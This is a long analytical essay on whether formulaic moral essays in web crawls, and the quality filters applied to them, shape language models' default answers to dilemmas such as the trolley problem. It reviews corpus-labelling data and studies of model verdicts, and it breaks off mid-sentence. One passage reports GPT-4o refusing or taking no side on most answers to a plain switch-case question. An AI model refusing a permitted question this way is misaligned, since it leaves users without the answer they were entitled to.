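# How formulaic moral essays in web corpora shape language models' default ethical reasoning

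## The question and the ways web text could shape moral answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text that people wrote for other purposes. Most of it comes from the web, and some of it discusses moral questions, as in student essays on euthanasia, debate pages on the death penalty, and explainers on famous thought experiments. Much of this moral writing follows a formula. The question is whether models learn the formula and respond to requests for moral advice with shallow stock positions, especially by settling dilemmas according to how many people are saved. If they do, developers might be able to change this habit by filtering out the formulaic text or replacing it with better text.

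Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a web corpus. A web corpus is a large collection of text from crawled pages, usually those gathered by the nonprofit Common Crawl. Midtraining is a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses smaller and more carefully chosen text. According to *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how passages about animal welfare shift a model's reasoning, developers increasingly use midtraining to teach models particular behaviors. At this point the model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning it first on example answers and then on preferences or rewards.

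A model's moral default is the position it takes and the style of reasoning it uses when the prompt asks for no particular moral view. Position and style can vary independently, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from people treating evidence about style as evidence about position.

### The trolley problem and the formulaic essay

The philosopher Philippa Foot posed the trolley problem in 1967, and her fellow philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named it and devised several of its best-known variants. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet many people who would pull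 the switch refuse to push the man. Philosophers have debated for half a century whether some principle justifies the difference.

A formulaic moral essay on the subject might run like this (the example is invented):

> The trolley problem is one of the most debated questions in ethics. Should one person die so that five may live? This essay will argue that pulling the switch is the right choice. According to utilitarianism, we should do the greatest good for the greatest number. Five lives are more than one, so a utilitarian would pull the switch. According to deontology, on the other hand, killing is always wrong, so a deontologist would not. Both theories have strengths and weaknesses. Utilitarianism saves more lives but can ignore individual rights. Deontology respects rights but can lead to worse outcomes. In the footbridge version many people feel differently, which shows how complex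 morality is. In conclusion, although there is no easy answer, saving five people is better than saving one.

A reader can check for the pattern without any view about trolleys:

- The thesis stands in the opening lines and comes back at the end almost unchanged.
- Moral theories enter by name, one after another, and each delivers a verdict in a sentence.
- Strengths and weaknesses arrive in matched pairs.
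- The conclusion uses nothing from the middle of the essay.
- Most sentences survive a change of subject. Put "rationing ventilators" where the trolley was and little else needs editing.

The last test matters most, since much good philosophy also opens with a thesis and works through objections. The footbridge sentence shows that the invented essay is formulaic. If saving five is simply better than saving one, the man should be pushed over the railing, and a writer who was thinking about the case would have to accept that or explain why not. The essay also gets deontology wrong, the family of moral views on which duties or rights require or forbid some acts regardless of the total outcome. Few deontologists hold that killing is always wrong.

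*Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on matters of public debate, paragraph by paragraph. The models' essays were more likely to open with a thesis, move into support and end with a proposal. In the collection labeled NYT, 29.4% of the models' transitions out of a supporting paragraph led straight to a proposal, compared with 12.3% for the human writers; in a second collection the figures were 17.7% and 7.2%. Asking the models for more varied essays changed this structure little. The models therefore wrote to a formula more than these human writers did. But the human essays came from public debate, not classrooms, so the comparison doesn't show where the models learned the formula.

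### Counting heads is not utilitarianism

Headcount utilitarianism here means settling a moral choice only by how many people are saved or harmed. In a life-and-death case, the headcount rule picks the act a with the smallest D(a), where D(a) is the number of people who die if someone does a.

Philosophers' utilitarianism is a different rule. The blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* gives a standard definition of its simplest form, act utilitarianism: the right action produces "the greatest total well-being, summed across everyone affected". That rule picks the act with the largest W(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + …, where each term is one person's wellbeing and the sum includes people who were never near the track. The two rules agree when every death reduces total wellbeing by the same amount, k, and nothing else differs between the options, because then W(a) = C − k·D(a) for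 some constant C. The usual version of the trolley problem gives no reason to doubt either condition, so it is poorly suited to telling the two rules apart.

In other cases, counting lives and utilitarian reasoning can give different answers. Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. The headcount is five to one in favor. A utilitarian also has to count the effects of the public learning that hospitals do this, and many utilitarians conclude that the surgeon should not kill the visitor. Or suppose the five people on the track have a week to live and the one on the side track is a child. A headcount still favors saving the five, but a sum of wellbeing may not.

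Saying that the bystander should save the five does not show that someone is a utilitarian. A deontologist can allow the switch because the one death is a side effect, and forbid the push because the man's death is the means of rescue. A contractualist, for whom an act is wrong if no one could justify it to everyone affected on principles they could not reasonably reject, may also allow the switch. "Pull the switch" is therefore weak evidence about a model's moral default. Approving of the push as well is better evidence. An even better test keeps the numbers fixed, varies promises, consent or life expectancy, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

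### Wei Dai's argument from scarce data

The worry that language models learn philosophy badly from web text comes from a short piece by Wei Dai, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). It starts from a familiar failure of the image generators of the time, which could produce convincing landscapes but also hands with six fingers. Several of the usual explanations concerned data: hands take up a tiny part of most pictures, they appear at low resolution, and developers had not collected enough good images of them.

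Dai then asked which of these explanations also apply to philosophy. Good philosophical text is scarce, philosophy makes up a low proportion of training data, and there is, in Dai's words, "Lots of unhelpful data labeled 'philosophy'". The remedies for hands do not apply, because nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or state the principles that make it good, and it is hard to recognize whether a model has improved at it. With hands, anyone can take more photographs and see when there are too many fingers. Dai later added that image models had become much better at drawing hands, though leading chatbots still miscounted the fingers in a picture. The improvement fits the argument, which treated hands as the easier problem to fix.

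The claim about moral essays goes beyond Dai's post in two ways. Dai did not say which text is unhelpful, so student essays and explainers are one reading of the phrase. Also, a scarcity of good text predicts poor reasoning in general, not a lean toward counting. Models may lean that way because "the greatest good for the greatest number" fits into half a sentence, and because a trolley case gives little information besides the numbers. This explanation is a guess that the scarcity argument does not support.

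A commenter replying to Dai distinguished two situations that affect whether filtering could work. Either good philosophical text exists but is hard to find, or people cannot reliably tell good philosophy from bad, in which case there may be nothing definite to find. Dai gave some credence to each. A better filter helps in the first situation, but in the second it mostly encodes somebody's preferences. Dai guessed that if time ran out, developers would "use their taste in philosophy to determine how to filter the dataset". Formulaic essays may be easier to filter than bad philosophy in general, because a filter can detect their fixed pattern without anyone having to decide who is right about the trolley problem.

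Others see the breadth of web text as a strength. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that models reason about morality far better than the average person, because a person can read only so many books while a model "basically knows the Internet". In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below those of doctoral students. If that is right, models do more than reproduce the average student essay.

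These judgments mostly concern what models can do, whereas a moral default is what they do unasked. Carlsmith (2026) makes the same distinction between capability and disposition in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, and expects disposition to be the main difficulty. A model might write a respectable seminar paper on request and still give most users a formulaic five-paragraph essay. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay in January 2026, Dai also raised the possibility that AI looks philosophically competent while missing important parts of how humans do philosophy.

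### Four links

For formulaic essays to be responsible for a model's moral default, four things have to be true:

1. Web corpora contain such essays in quantity.
2. The model learns positions from them, and not only a style.
3. The effect survives post-training.
4. It shows in answers to ordinary questions.

The claim is true only if all four links in the chain hold. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. Even if the claim is true, replacing the essays would help only if models learned something better from the replacement text.

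Student essays exist in bulk. *DACTYL* (2025), a corpus of human and machine-written text, drew a random sample of 100,000 essays from a single collection, Ivy Panda. That figure covers essays on every subject, so it does not show how many are about morality. It also does not show how many of those would pass a quality filter, a program that scores web pages and keeps the high-scoring ones for training. A neat five-paragraph essay could plausibly score well or badly.

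Whether a model learns positions or only style is harder to settle. One method is to look for verbatim matches between a model's output and its training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) did this for the moral answers of OLMo 2, whose training data is open to inspection, and found that most of the matching text came from large-scale web data. According to the same study, however, matches with later-stage training text may reflect how the model expresses moral reasoning and not where it acquired the moral knowledge. This caution also applies to essays, since a model could learn phrases such as "on the other hand, a deontologist would" from them and its verdicts from other text.

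Moral habits learned from web text may not survive post-training. The people who write the example answers for that stage have their own ideas of a good reply, and even values that researchers put in on purpose can fade. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started from a model midtrained toward compassion. The model scored 58.0% on an English test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, and 46.4% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness data. A habit that nobody intended might fade in the same way, or might last because nobody trains against it.

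The last link concerns the questions people actually ask. Few users face a trolley problem. They want to know whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home, and in such cases there is often nothing to count. A model could therefore resolve every textbook dilemma by counting the people affected, yet not reason that way about the decisions that matter to users.

### Rival explanations

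If a chatbot answers moral dilemmas in a stock way, post-training might be the cause. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that models pick up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning during alignment training, without the development that produces it in people, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". If so, the talk of dignity and universal rights comes from post-training, and cleaning the web corpus would do little to change it.

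*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that at least part of what shapes models' moral answers originates before post-training. It examined models' internal representations of the five kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory, from psychology, and found that base models already represent all five separately. Post-training reorganized this structure rather than creating it. The two findings can both hold, because a model can represent loyalty and fairness as different things without reaching a moral verdict or arguing for one. The useful comparison is between a base model and the assistant made from it, on the same dilemmas.

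The wording of a question may also shape the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the way a questioner presents a dilemma, or asks for the answer, changes whom models blame even when the moral facts stay the same. The trolley problem poses a particular difficulty because it is famous. A well-known test prompt opens with "You know the Trolley Problem". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of earlier work, points out that this opening may trigger trained defaults instead of the reasoning about the trade-off that the experimenter wanted. The replication therefore included a variant that describes the trolley, the lever and the people without naming the problem, and others that reverse the order of "yes" and "no" or change who is acting. If removing the name changed the verdict, that would support the web-text explanation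 in part, since the model would have a memorized answer to the trolley problem, but it would also count against the idea that web text had taught the model a general habit of comparing the number of lives at stake.

Some test items also explicitly ask the model to apply a moral theory. *Where Paths Split* (2026), a study of how to steer moral reasoning inside a model, used prompts from the ETHICS benchmark that ask whether an action is acceptable "from a deontological perspective" or which of two situations is more pleasant from a utilitarian one. These prompts suit the study's purpose, but a model that names theories in response is only answering the question. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley scenarios under ten framings, including a plain default and others that named a theory. In a self-sacrifice scenario, "yes" answers fell from 100% under the default framing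 to 69% under the deontological one and 29% under one that stressed the law. Only the default framing provides evidence about a model's moral default, and pooling results from all ten would obscure it.

### The missing experiment

To test the effect of formulaic moral essays directly, researchers would train copies of one model on corpora that differ only in their share of these essays. For one copy, they would replace all the essays with other moral writing of similar length and topic. For another, they would increase the essays' share (called upsampling). Every copy would then go through the same post-training and answer everyday moral questions that don't mention a theory or a famous thought experiment.

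No published experiment appears to have added or removed moral essays during pretraining to test their effect on a model's ethical reasoning. Researchers have done this with text about AI systems, which shows that the design is workable. *Assert, don't describe*, the nearest study on moral text, changed linguistic features of passages about animal welfare and measured how the model reasoned afterward. It covered only one moral topic, and it varied features within documents, whereas the claim about essays concerns a whole genre.

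The gap exists partly because direct tests take a lot of computing. Training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training documents affected a given output, is a substitute that takes less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used it to find web documents linked to a kind of broad misbehavior in models. The paper states that the link is a correlation, and that the direct test, filtering or adding such documents during training, required more computing than was available.

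## What web crawls contain and what quality filters keep

Two research groups have sorted large parts of Common Crawl by subject and kind of page. In principle, their work makes it possible to count the formulaic moral essays in a web corpus and how many remain after developers filter it. But neither group was studying moral essays, and their categories fit such essays badly.

Common Crawl is also much smaller than the web. Its main crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the crawl is "very, very small" relative to the number of addresses that exist. A type of text's share of the crawl describes what developers train on, and may differ from its share of the web.

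### Where a moral essay would fall in WebOrganizer

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which labels each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the subject matter, and the format covers style, purpose and venue, so a recipe has the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. The researchers started with 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, then removed junk with simple rules and dropped duplicates, leaving 200 billion tokens. They used a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label a sample of pages, trained two small classifiers on those labels, and applied the classifiers to the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was fairly confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

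None of the 48 classes is "essay" or "ethics". Philosophy belongs to Literature, along with literary criticism and linguistics. The labeling instructions place social issues under Politics, and they place an educational page under whatever subject it teaches. An essay on the trolley problem would therefore probably count as Literature, but one on euthanasia could count as Health or Politics. These are the classes where moral writing seems most likely to fall:

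| Class | What it includes | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | |
| Politics | social issues, campaigns, legislation | 7.9% |
| Health | medicine, mental health | 6.5% |
| Literature | philosophy, criticism, linguistics | 4.9% |
| Religion | spirituality | 4.8% |
| Social Life | family, friends, relationships | 4.8% |
| Crime & Law | law enforcement | 3.1% |
| *Formats* | | |
| Personal Blog | individuals' experiences and opinions | 22.9% |
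| Comment Section | discussion forums, comments on articles | 8.3% |
| Nonfiction Writing | editorials, long reads, professional essays | 6.6% |
| Knowledge Article | neutral reference pages such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% |
| Academic Writing | research papers, theses, literature reviews | 2.7% |

None of the formats clearly fits a student essay. The definition of Nonfiction Writing mentions essays, but only those by "journalists and other professional writers". Academic Writing is the nearest alternative, but its examples are all more advanced than a school assignment. If the essay is behind a paywall and the crawler captured only a preview, it belongs in Truncated, the format for incomplete pages.

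Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10 (0 means the labels are unrelated and 1 means they are identical). If Literature and Nonfiction Writing were fully independent, pages with both labels would make up 4.9% × 6.6%, or about 0.3% of the corpus, which is some 650 million tokens. The true overlap is probably larger, since books are a natural subject for essays. An unknown share of these pages is about ethics, and the estimate leaves out moral essays in other classes.

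### Counting formulaic ethics pages with Essential-Web

A second corpus, Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), has finer labels. It contains 23.6 billion English-language pages, about 24 trillion tokens, from 101 crawls that Common Crawl made between 2013 and 2024. A small language model labeled each page in 12 categories, including subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level. The subject codes follow the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use. Codes beginning with 1 cover philosophy and psychology, and in Dewey numbering those beginning with 17 cover ethics.

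The paper builds its own subsets, such as a collection of mathematics pages, by filtering on these labels. The same method would work for formulaic ethics pages:

1. Keep every page whose main or secondary subject code begins with 17.
2. Of these, keep the document types Academic Writing, Knowledge Article, Nonfiction Writing and Personal Blog. (Essential-Web reuses WebOrganizer's formats.)
3. Keep pages with "basic" reasoning, which means minimal explanation and some summary, or "intermediate" reasoning, which means structured thinking with some connected steps. Drop pages with no reasoning and those with advanced or exceptional reasoning.
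4. Keep pages written for a general audience or at high school level. Add undergraduate level to include college essays.
5. Read a random sample of what remains and mark which pages follow the formula of the invented trolley essay.

If the first four steps return K pages and readers judge a fraction p of the sample to be formulaic, the filtered set holds about pK formulaic pages. The filter will also have rejected some formulaic pages, so the readers should sample the R ethics pages that steps 2 to 4 rejected. If a fraction q of those are formulaic, the total among pages with an ethics code is about pK + qR.

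Hojel and colleagues published the labels but no count of ethics pages. The count would take little computing, because Essential AI also released a random sample of one trillion tokens, already divided by two-digit subject code. A researcher could count the pages in the ethics part alone and multiply by about 24.

#### What the filter would miss

The first step would remove many moral essays, because the classifier may put an essay on the death penalty under social sciences and one on euthanasia under medicine. Each page can have two subject codes, which helps, but moral essays are nearly always about something besides morality. The same problem occurs even in mathematics, a more self-contained subject. When Hojel and colleagues labeled FineMath 3+, a collection of mathematical web pages, only 61.9% of the pages had mathematics as either subject. Physics and economics were common among the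 rest.

The researchers also measured misses directly. They picked 42 websites that are almost entirely about mathematics and checked how many of their pages the mathematics code caught. It caught 97.6%, while keeping only about half a percent of the crawl. A large student-essay site could be used to test the ethics filter in the same way. Essential AI's *Essential-Web* lists a web address for every page, so a researcher could pull out the site's essays on euthanasia or animal testing and measure what share the filter finds.

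#### What it would catch by mistake

Steps 1 to 4 would also return texts that may not be formulaic, such as a clear encyclopedia entry on Kant for high school readers or a blog post by someone deciding whether to look after a parent at home. The labels describe subject, genre and level, but not whether an argument develops, so the reading in step 5 is necessary.

Duplicates would inflate the count too. Hojel and colleagues removed exact copies across the whole corpus but near-copies only within each snapshot, so an essay that a site edited lightly between crawls can appear several times. Removing near-copies catches pages with largely the same wording, so a hundred essays with the same structure in different words would all stay in.

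#### How far to trust the labels

The paper compares its labels with those of two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure is a version of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is how often two annotators agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On random pages the two-digit subject codes reach 0.81 and the three-digit codes only 0.63, which is a reason to stop at 17 and not try to separate medical ethics from ethical theory.

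Reasoning depth looks better, at 0.87, but chance agreement on it was already 89%. The paper offers two general explanations for figures like this. A few labels may cover most pages, or the scoring may be too lenient, since it counts any overlap between two annotators' labels as agreement. If the first is right, the label may do little to distinguish one ethics essay from another.

Six people labeled 1,150 pages in four of the categories, including reasoning depth and education level. Pairs of people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54, and people agreed with two language models at 0.48 to 0.74. Each person agreed more with the models than with the other people, which Hojel and colleagues take as support for using models as the reference. This is a little worrying for moral essays, because the labels depend on how language models classify reasoning, and models that write formulaic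 essays themselves may overrate such essays.

### How two common filters score a page

Developers rarely train on a whole crawl. They usually apply a quality filter first, and two open filters have become standard points of comparison.

FineWeb-Edu contains about 1.3 trillion tokens of web text, selected for educational value from Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, rate how educational web pages were. It then trained a model of 110 million parameters to predict those ratings, because running the large model on every page would have cost far too much.

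The DCLM classifier scores how closely a page resembles two kinds of example text. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers that come mostly from conversations with GPT-4. The other comes from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DCLM-baseline, the dataset built with this classifier, keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages that survive earlier cleaning.

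The DCLM classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words. It can detect phrases common in explanations, such as "for example" and "in conclusion", but not whether an essay restates its thesis at the end or whether its conclusion follows from anything. FineWeb-Edu's model is much larger and was trained to predict ratings of whole pages, so it could in principle respond to structure. But those ratings measure usefulness for teaching, and a page can explain utilitarianism well enough for a class while reasoning badly about the case it discusses.

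### What the filters do to the mix of pages

A filter that scores pages one at a time still changes the overall mix, because some kinds of page score higher than others. To measure this, Wettig and colleagues took the 200 billion tokens they had labeled, kept the roughly 30 billion that scored highest under each filter, and calculated each class's share of what was left. The figures in brackets compare that share with the class's share before filtering.

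| Class | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | |
| Politics | 8.5% (×1.1) | 12.4% (×1.6) |
| Health | 14.3% (×2.2) | 7.6% (×1.2) |
| Literature | 5.9% (×1.2) | 7.7% (×1.6) |
| Religion | 8.1% (×1.7) | 5.7% (×1.2) |
| Social Life | 1.3% (×0.3) | 4.4% (×0.9) |
| Crime & Law | 2.2% (×0.7) | 3.3% (×1.1) |
| *Formats* | | |
| Personal Blog | 16.2% (×0.7) | 26.0% (×1.1) |
| Comment Section | 4.4% (×0.5) | 12.4% (×1.5) |
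| Nonfiction Writing | 13.7% (×2.1) | 11.0% (×1.7) |
| Knowledge Article | 15.2% (×4.2) | 6.9% (×1.9) |
| Academic Writing | 9.7% (×3.6) | 4.9% (×1.8) |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both raise the share of the three formats that hold most explanatory prose, but they differ in how much informal writing they keep. FineWeb-Edu halves the share of comment sections and cuts Social Life by more than two-thirds, while DCLM raises the share of comment sections and barely changes Social Life.

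Because each filter discarded about 85% of the text, a category could lose much of its text even as its share grew. By these figures, FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 63% of Knowledge Article text, 31% of Nonfiction Writing, 18% of Literature and 4% of Social Life. A different cutoff would change these percentages.

#### The 84% result

Wettig and colleagues then asked how much of a filter's benefit comes from this change in the mix alone. They trained models of about a billion parameters on different selections of text and tested them on nine benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 51.6%, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection averaged 54.2%. For a third model, they copied FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each class. It averaged 53.8%, achieving 84% of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's selection.

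The same procedure recovered only 35% of the DCLM classifier's gain, so that classifier's benefit depends much more on which pages it selects within a class.

FineWeb-Edu's filter picks distinctly unusual pages within each class, though this adds little to the benchmark scores. The evidence is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text it has not seen (lower is better). It was 12.1 for the unfiltered model, 12.9 for the one with copied proportions and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's actual selection. The experiment therefore doesn't show that formulaic and thoughtful essays of the same kind have similar chances of being kept. None of the nine benchmarks tests how a model argues about a moral question, so the result leaves open whether selection within classes affects those arguments.

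#### Tuning the mix to benchmarks

Developers can also set the proportions deliberately. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The predicted mixture cut Literature from 4.9% to 1.3% and raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 25.5%. Philosophy belongs to the Literature class, so it shrinks too, however good the individual pages are. Optimizing for each benchmark alone produced very different mixtures, and the researchers conclude that "data quality" depends on the intended task. Hugging Face likewise says that "high quality" is not a well-defined term.

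### Do the filters favor formulaic essays?

Wettig and colleagues did not study moral essays separately, so any conclusion about those essays from their results is an inference from how the filters work and how they affect broad classes of text.

The quantity of interest is a ratio. Let F be the amount of formulaic moral writing in a corpus and G the amount of all other moral writing, and let k_F and k_G be the fractions of each that a filter keeps. After filtering, the ratio of formulaic to other moral writing is

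(F / G) × (k_F / k_G).

A filter could remove most formulaic essays and still leave the remaining moral text more formulaic than before, if it removes a larger share of the other moral text.

An essay that defines two moral theories and applies each to a case looks like teaching material, so the model that rates educational value for FineWeb-Edu will probably give it a decent score. The text that FineWeb-Edu removes most heavily includes comment threads and pages about family and relationships, where people argue about what a particular person should do, often in detail and without naming any theories. That writing is frequently careless, but it is closer to the questions users ask chatbots.

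The DCLM classifier might also favor formulaic essays because they sound like a chatbot. Its example text consists mostly of GPT-4's answers, and *Argument Collapse* found that language models' essays keep to a fixed structure more than human ones do. A student essay full of the same stock phrases may therefore score well. However, this filter raises the share of comment sections and barely changes the share of Social Life, so it removes less informal writing than FineWeb-Edu does.

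Some evidence suggests that the filters could make moral text less formulaic. FineWeb-Edu more than triples the share of Academic Writing, the category that includes philosophy journal articles, and both filters raise the share of professional nonfiction. Both also sharply cut product pages, perhaps including some that advertise essay services. Weak essays with obvious mistakes may also get low scores. On balance, FineWeb-Edu probably increases the share of formulaic moral writing relative to everyday discussion. Whether either filter increases it relative to serious philosophy is unknown.

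The question would be easy to settle. Essential AI provides a DCLM score and an approximate FineWeb-Edu score for every page in the corpus. Someone who had already labeled a sample of ethics pages as formulaic or not could apply each filter's cutoff to the two groups and measure k_F and k_G directly.

### Pages written by AI

Formulaic essays no longer come only from students, since anyone can have a chatbot write one and post it. These two corpora provide little evidence of how much chatbot-written text is online. WebOrganizer's pages come from crawls that end in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures describe the web before chatbots were widely used. Essential-Web adds 12 later snapshots but stops in September 2024, and its entry in Amazon's registry of open data, AWS's *Essential-Web v1.0*, lists it as not updated.

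Essential-Web has a document type called Machine-Generated, but its examples are placeholder text and garbled output. A fluent chatbot essay on euthanasia would get the same labels as one by a student.

The snapshot dates offer a partial way around this. A researcher could run the ethics filter separately on crawls from before and after the end of 2022 and see whether the share of formulaic pages rose. AI writing could explain a rise, but so could other changes in the web or in Common Crawl's choice of sites. Deduplication also complicates the comparison, because a page that appears in identical form in many snapshots is kept in only one.

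The DCLM classifier favors text that resembles GPT-4's answers, so it may well score a chatbot's essay above one by a student or a philosopher. If AI-written essays are now common in new crawls, developers who apply the classifier to those crawls could be selecting for formulaic essays without intending to.

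## Do models decide dilemmas by counting heads?

Formulaic essays can only have taught models to decide by counting heads if models do decide that way. In dilemmas like the switch version of the trolley problem, nearly all models choose to save the larger number. But most of them refuse if that requires killing someone directly, even though the numbers are the same, so those models don't decide by headcount alone.

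### Same numbers, different answers

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was more likely than GPT-4o to endorse sacrificing one person for five. They asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a replication by Johannes Himmelreich, tested four OpenAI models. The original prompt names the trolley problem, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requests a yes or no along with the number of deaths. The table compares this prompt with two variants, one that describes the scene instead of naming the problem and one that keeps the name but asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Each figure is the number of answers out of 100 that were "yes", in favor of sacrificing the one person.

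| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o gave 14 "yes" answers and 17 "no" answers to pulling the lever. The other 69 were refusals or took no side, so the low "yes" count mostly reflects non-answers rather than moral objections. Himmelreich concludes that the advisory wording, "Should I", triggered safety behavior, and that without it all four models give the utilitarian answer to the switch case.

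The refusals seem to be the main reason for the low figure, but "Should I" can't be the whole cause, because the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o said yes every time. Both successful rewordings also dropped the request for the number of deaths, so more than one thing changed. In another variant, "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o stopped refusing but answered "no" 59 times out of 100. The four models agree under two wordings, but not under every wording.

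Two other results give reason for caution about any single figure. GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the switch case 91% of the time even when "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, so its perfect scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o almost never endorsed pushing. The reasoning models refused to answer the original prompt more than half the time, and they endorsed pushing most often when the prompt described the scene. The figure for o3 was 43 with the description and 9 when the prompt asked about permissibility, which o3 nearly always answered. The dilemma's famous name may trigger a memorized "don't push", in which case web text about the footbridge makes o3 less inclined to count heads. But the two prompts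 also ask different questions, so this is only a guess.

Himmelreich describes the switch results as a utilitarian default and finds it worrying because a default doesn't respond to the features of the case. But with both scenes described, GPT-4o always pulled the lever in the switch case and never pushed the man in the footbridge case, so something other than the number of deaths determined its answers. That doesn't show that it weighed anything, because "pull the lever, don't push the man" is a stock pair of answers that a model could have memorized.

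*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in ten smaller models from several companies, each with at most 26 billion parameters. Its benchmark has 90 dilemmas, and some prompts include a ranked list of moral rules for the model to follow. In the switch case, all ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. On the footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of runs, even when the list ranked minimizing human harm first. They were even less willing to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs, although all four cases trade one life for five.

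The paper also reports a "strong deontological default" in nine of the ten models, but the evidence for this finding is weaker. The researchers scored each model's uninstructed choices against four ranked lists and looked for the best fit. They warn that scores on different lists are not comparable, partly because models' trained defaults satisfy some lists more easily. The contrast between the four cases doesn't depend on those scores.

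Singh and colleagues attribute the reluctance to safety training, which teaches models to avoid text that looks harmful. They didn't compare the models with their base versions, so this remains an interpretation. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, could also explain the reluctance, since it would lead models to prefer doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier study that found more omission bias in language models than in people, though with only 13 pairs of scenarios. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases in which the larger group survives if the model does nothing and dies if it acts. A model with omission bias would then favor the larger group.

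### Newer models agree about the switch and split on harder cases

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models that were at or near the frontier in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times with its reasoning mode off (or at its lowest setting) and three times with it on, and chose a label for its own ethical framework from a list of six.

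All five models judged pulling the lever permissible and labeled their reasoning utilitarian. But GPT-5.5's explanation included a deontological reason, that the lone worker "is not being used as a means", and Claude's included the start of a similar point. A model can therefore call its reasoning utilitarian while relying partly on non-utilitarian reasons.

With reasoning off, the five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. The 21 included footbridge variants, torture to find a ticking bomb, and taboo acts that harm nobody. Agreement on them was close to chance. If the models shared a rule of counting heads, they would have agreed on at least the footbridge variants.

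Utilitarian and deontological labels together made up at least three-quarters of the answers, but the balance differed by model:

- Gemini 3 Flash called about 59% of its judgments utilitarian.
- DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning off, was nearly even, at 43% utilitarian and 46% deontological.
- GPT-5.5, with reasoning off, chose deontological more often, 41% to 30%.

These labels are weak evidence about how the models reached their verdicts. Turning on reasoning changed the label on 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict on only 1% to 9%. Madur also points out that the famous cases are almost certainly in every model's training data, so agreement on the switch case may partly reflect memorization.

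### Reasons given before and after the answer

Reading a model's reasons might be a better way to learn what it weighs. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 short dilemmas they modeled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, the car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five people, and the groups can differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. In one condition the model reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other it explained its decision afterward.

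Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. The researchers counted eight as consequentialist, meaning that they judge an act by its outcome, and eight as deontological. They then computed

gap = (share of reasons that are consequentialist) − (share that are deontological),

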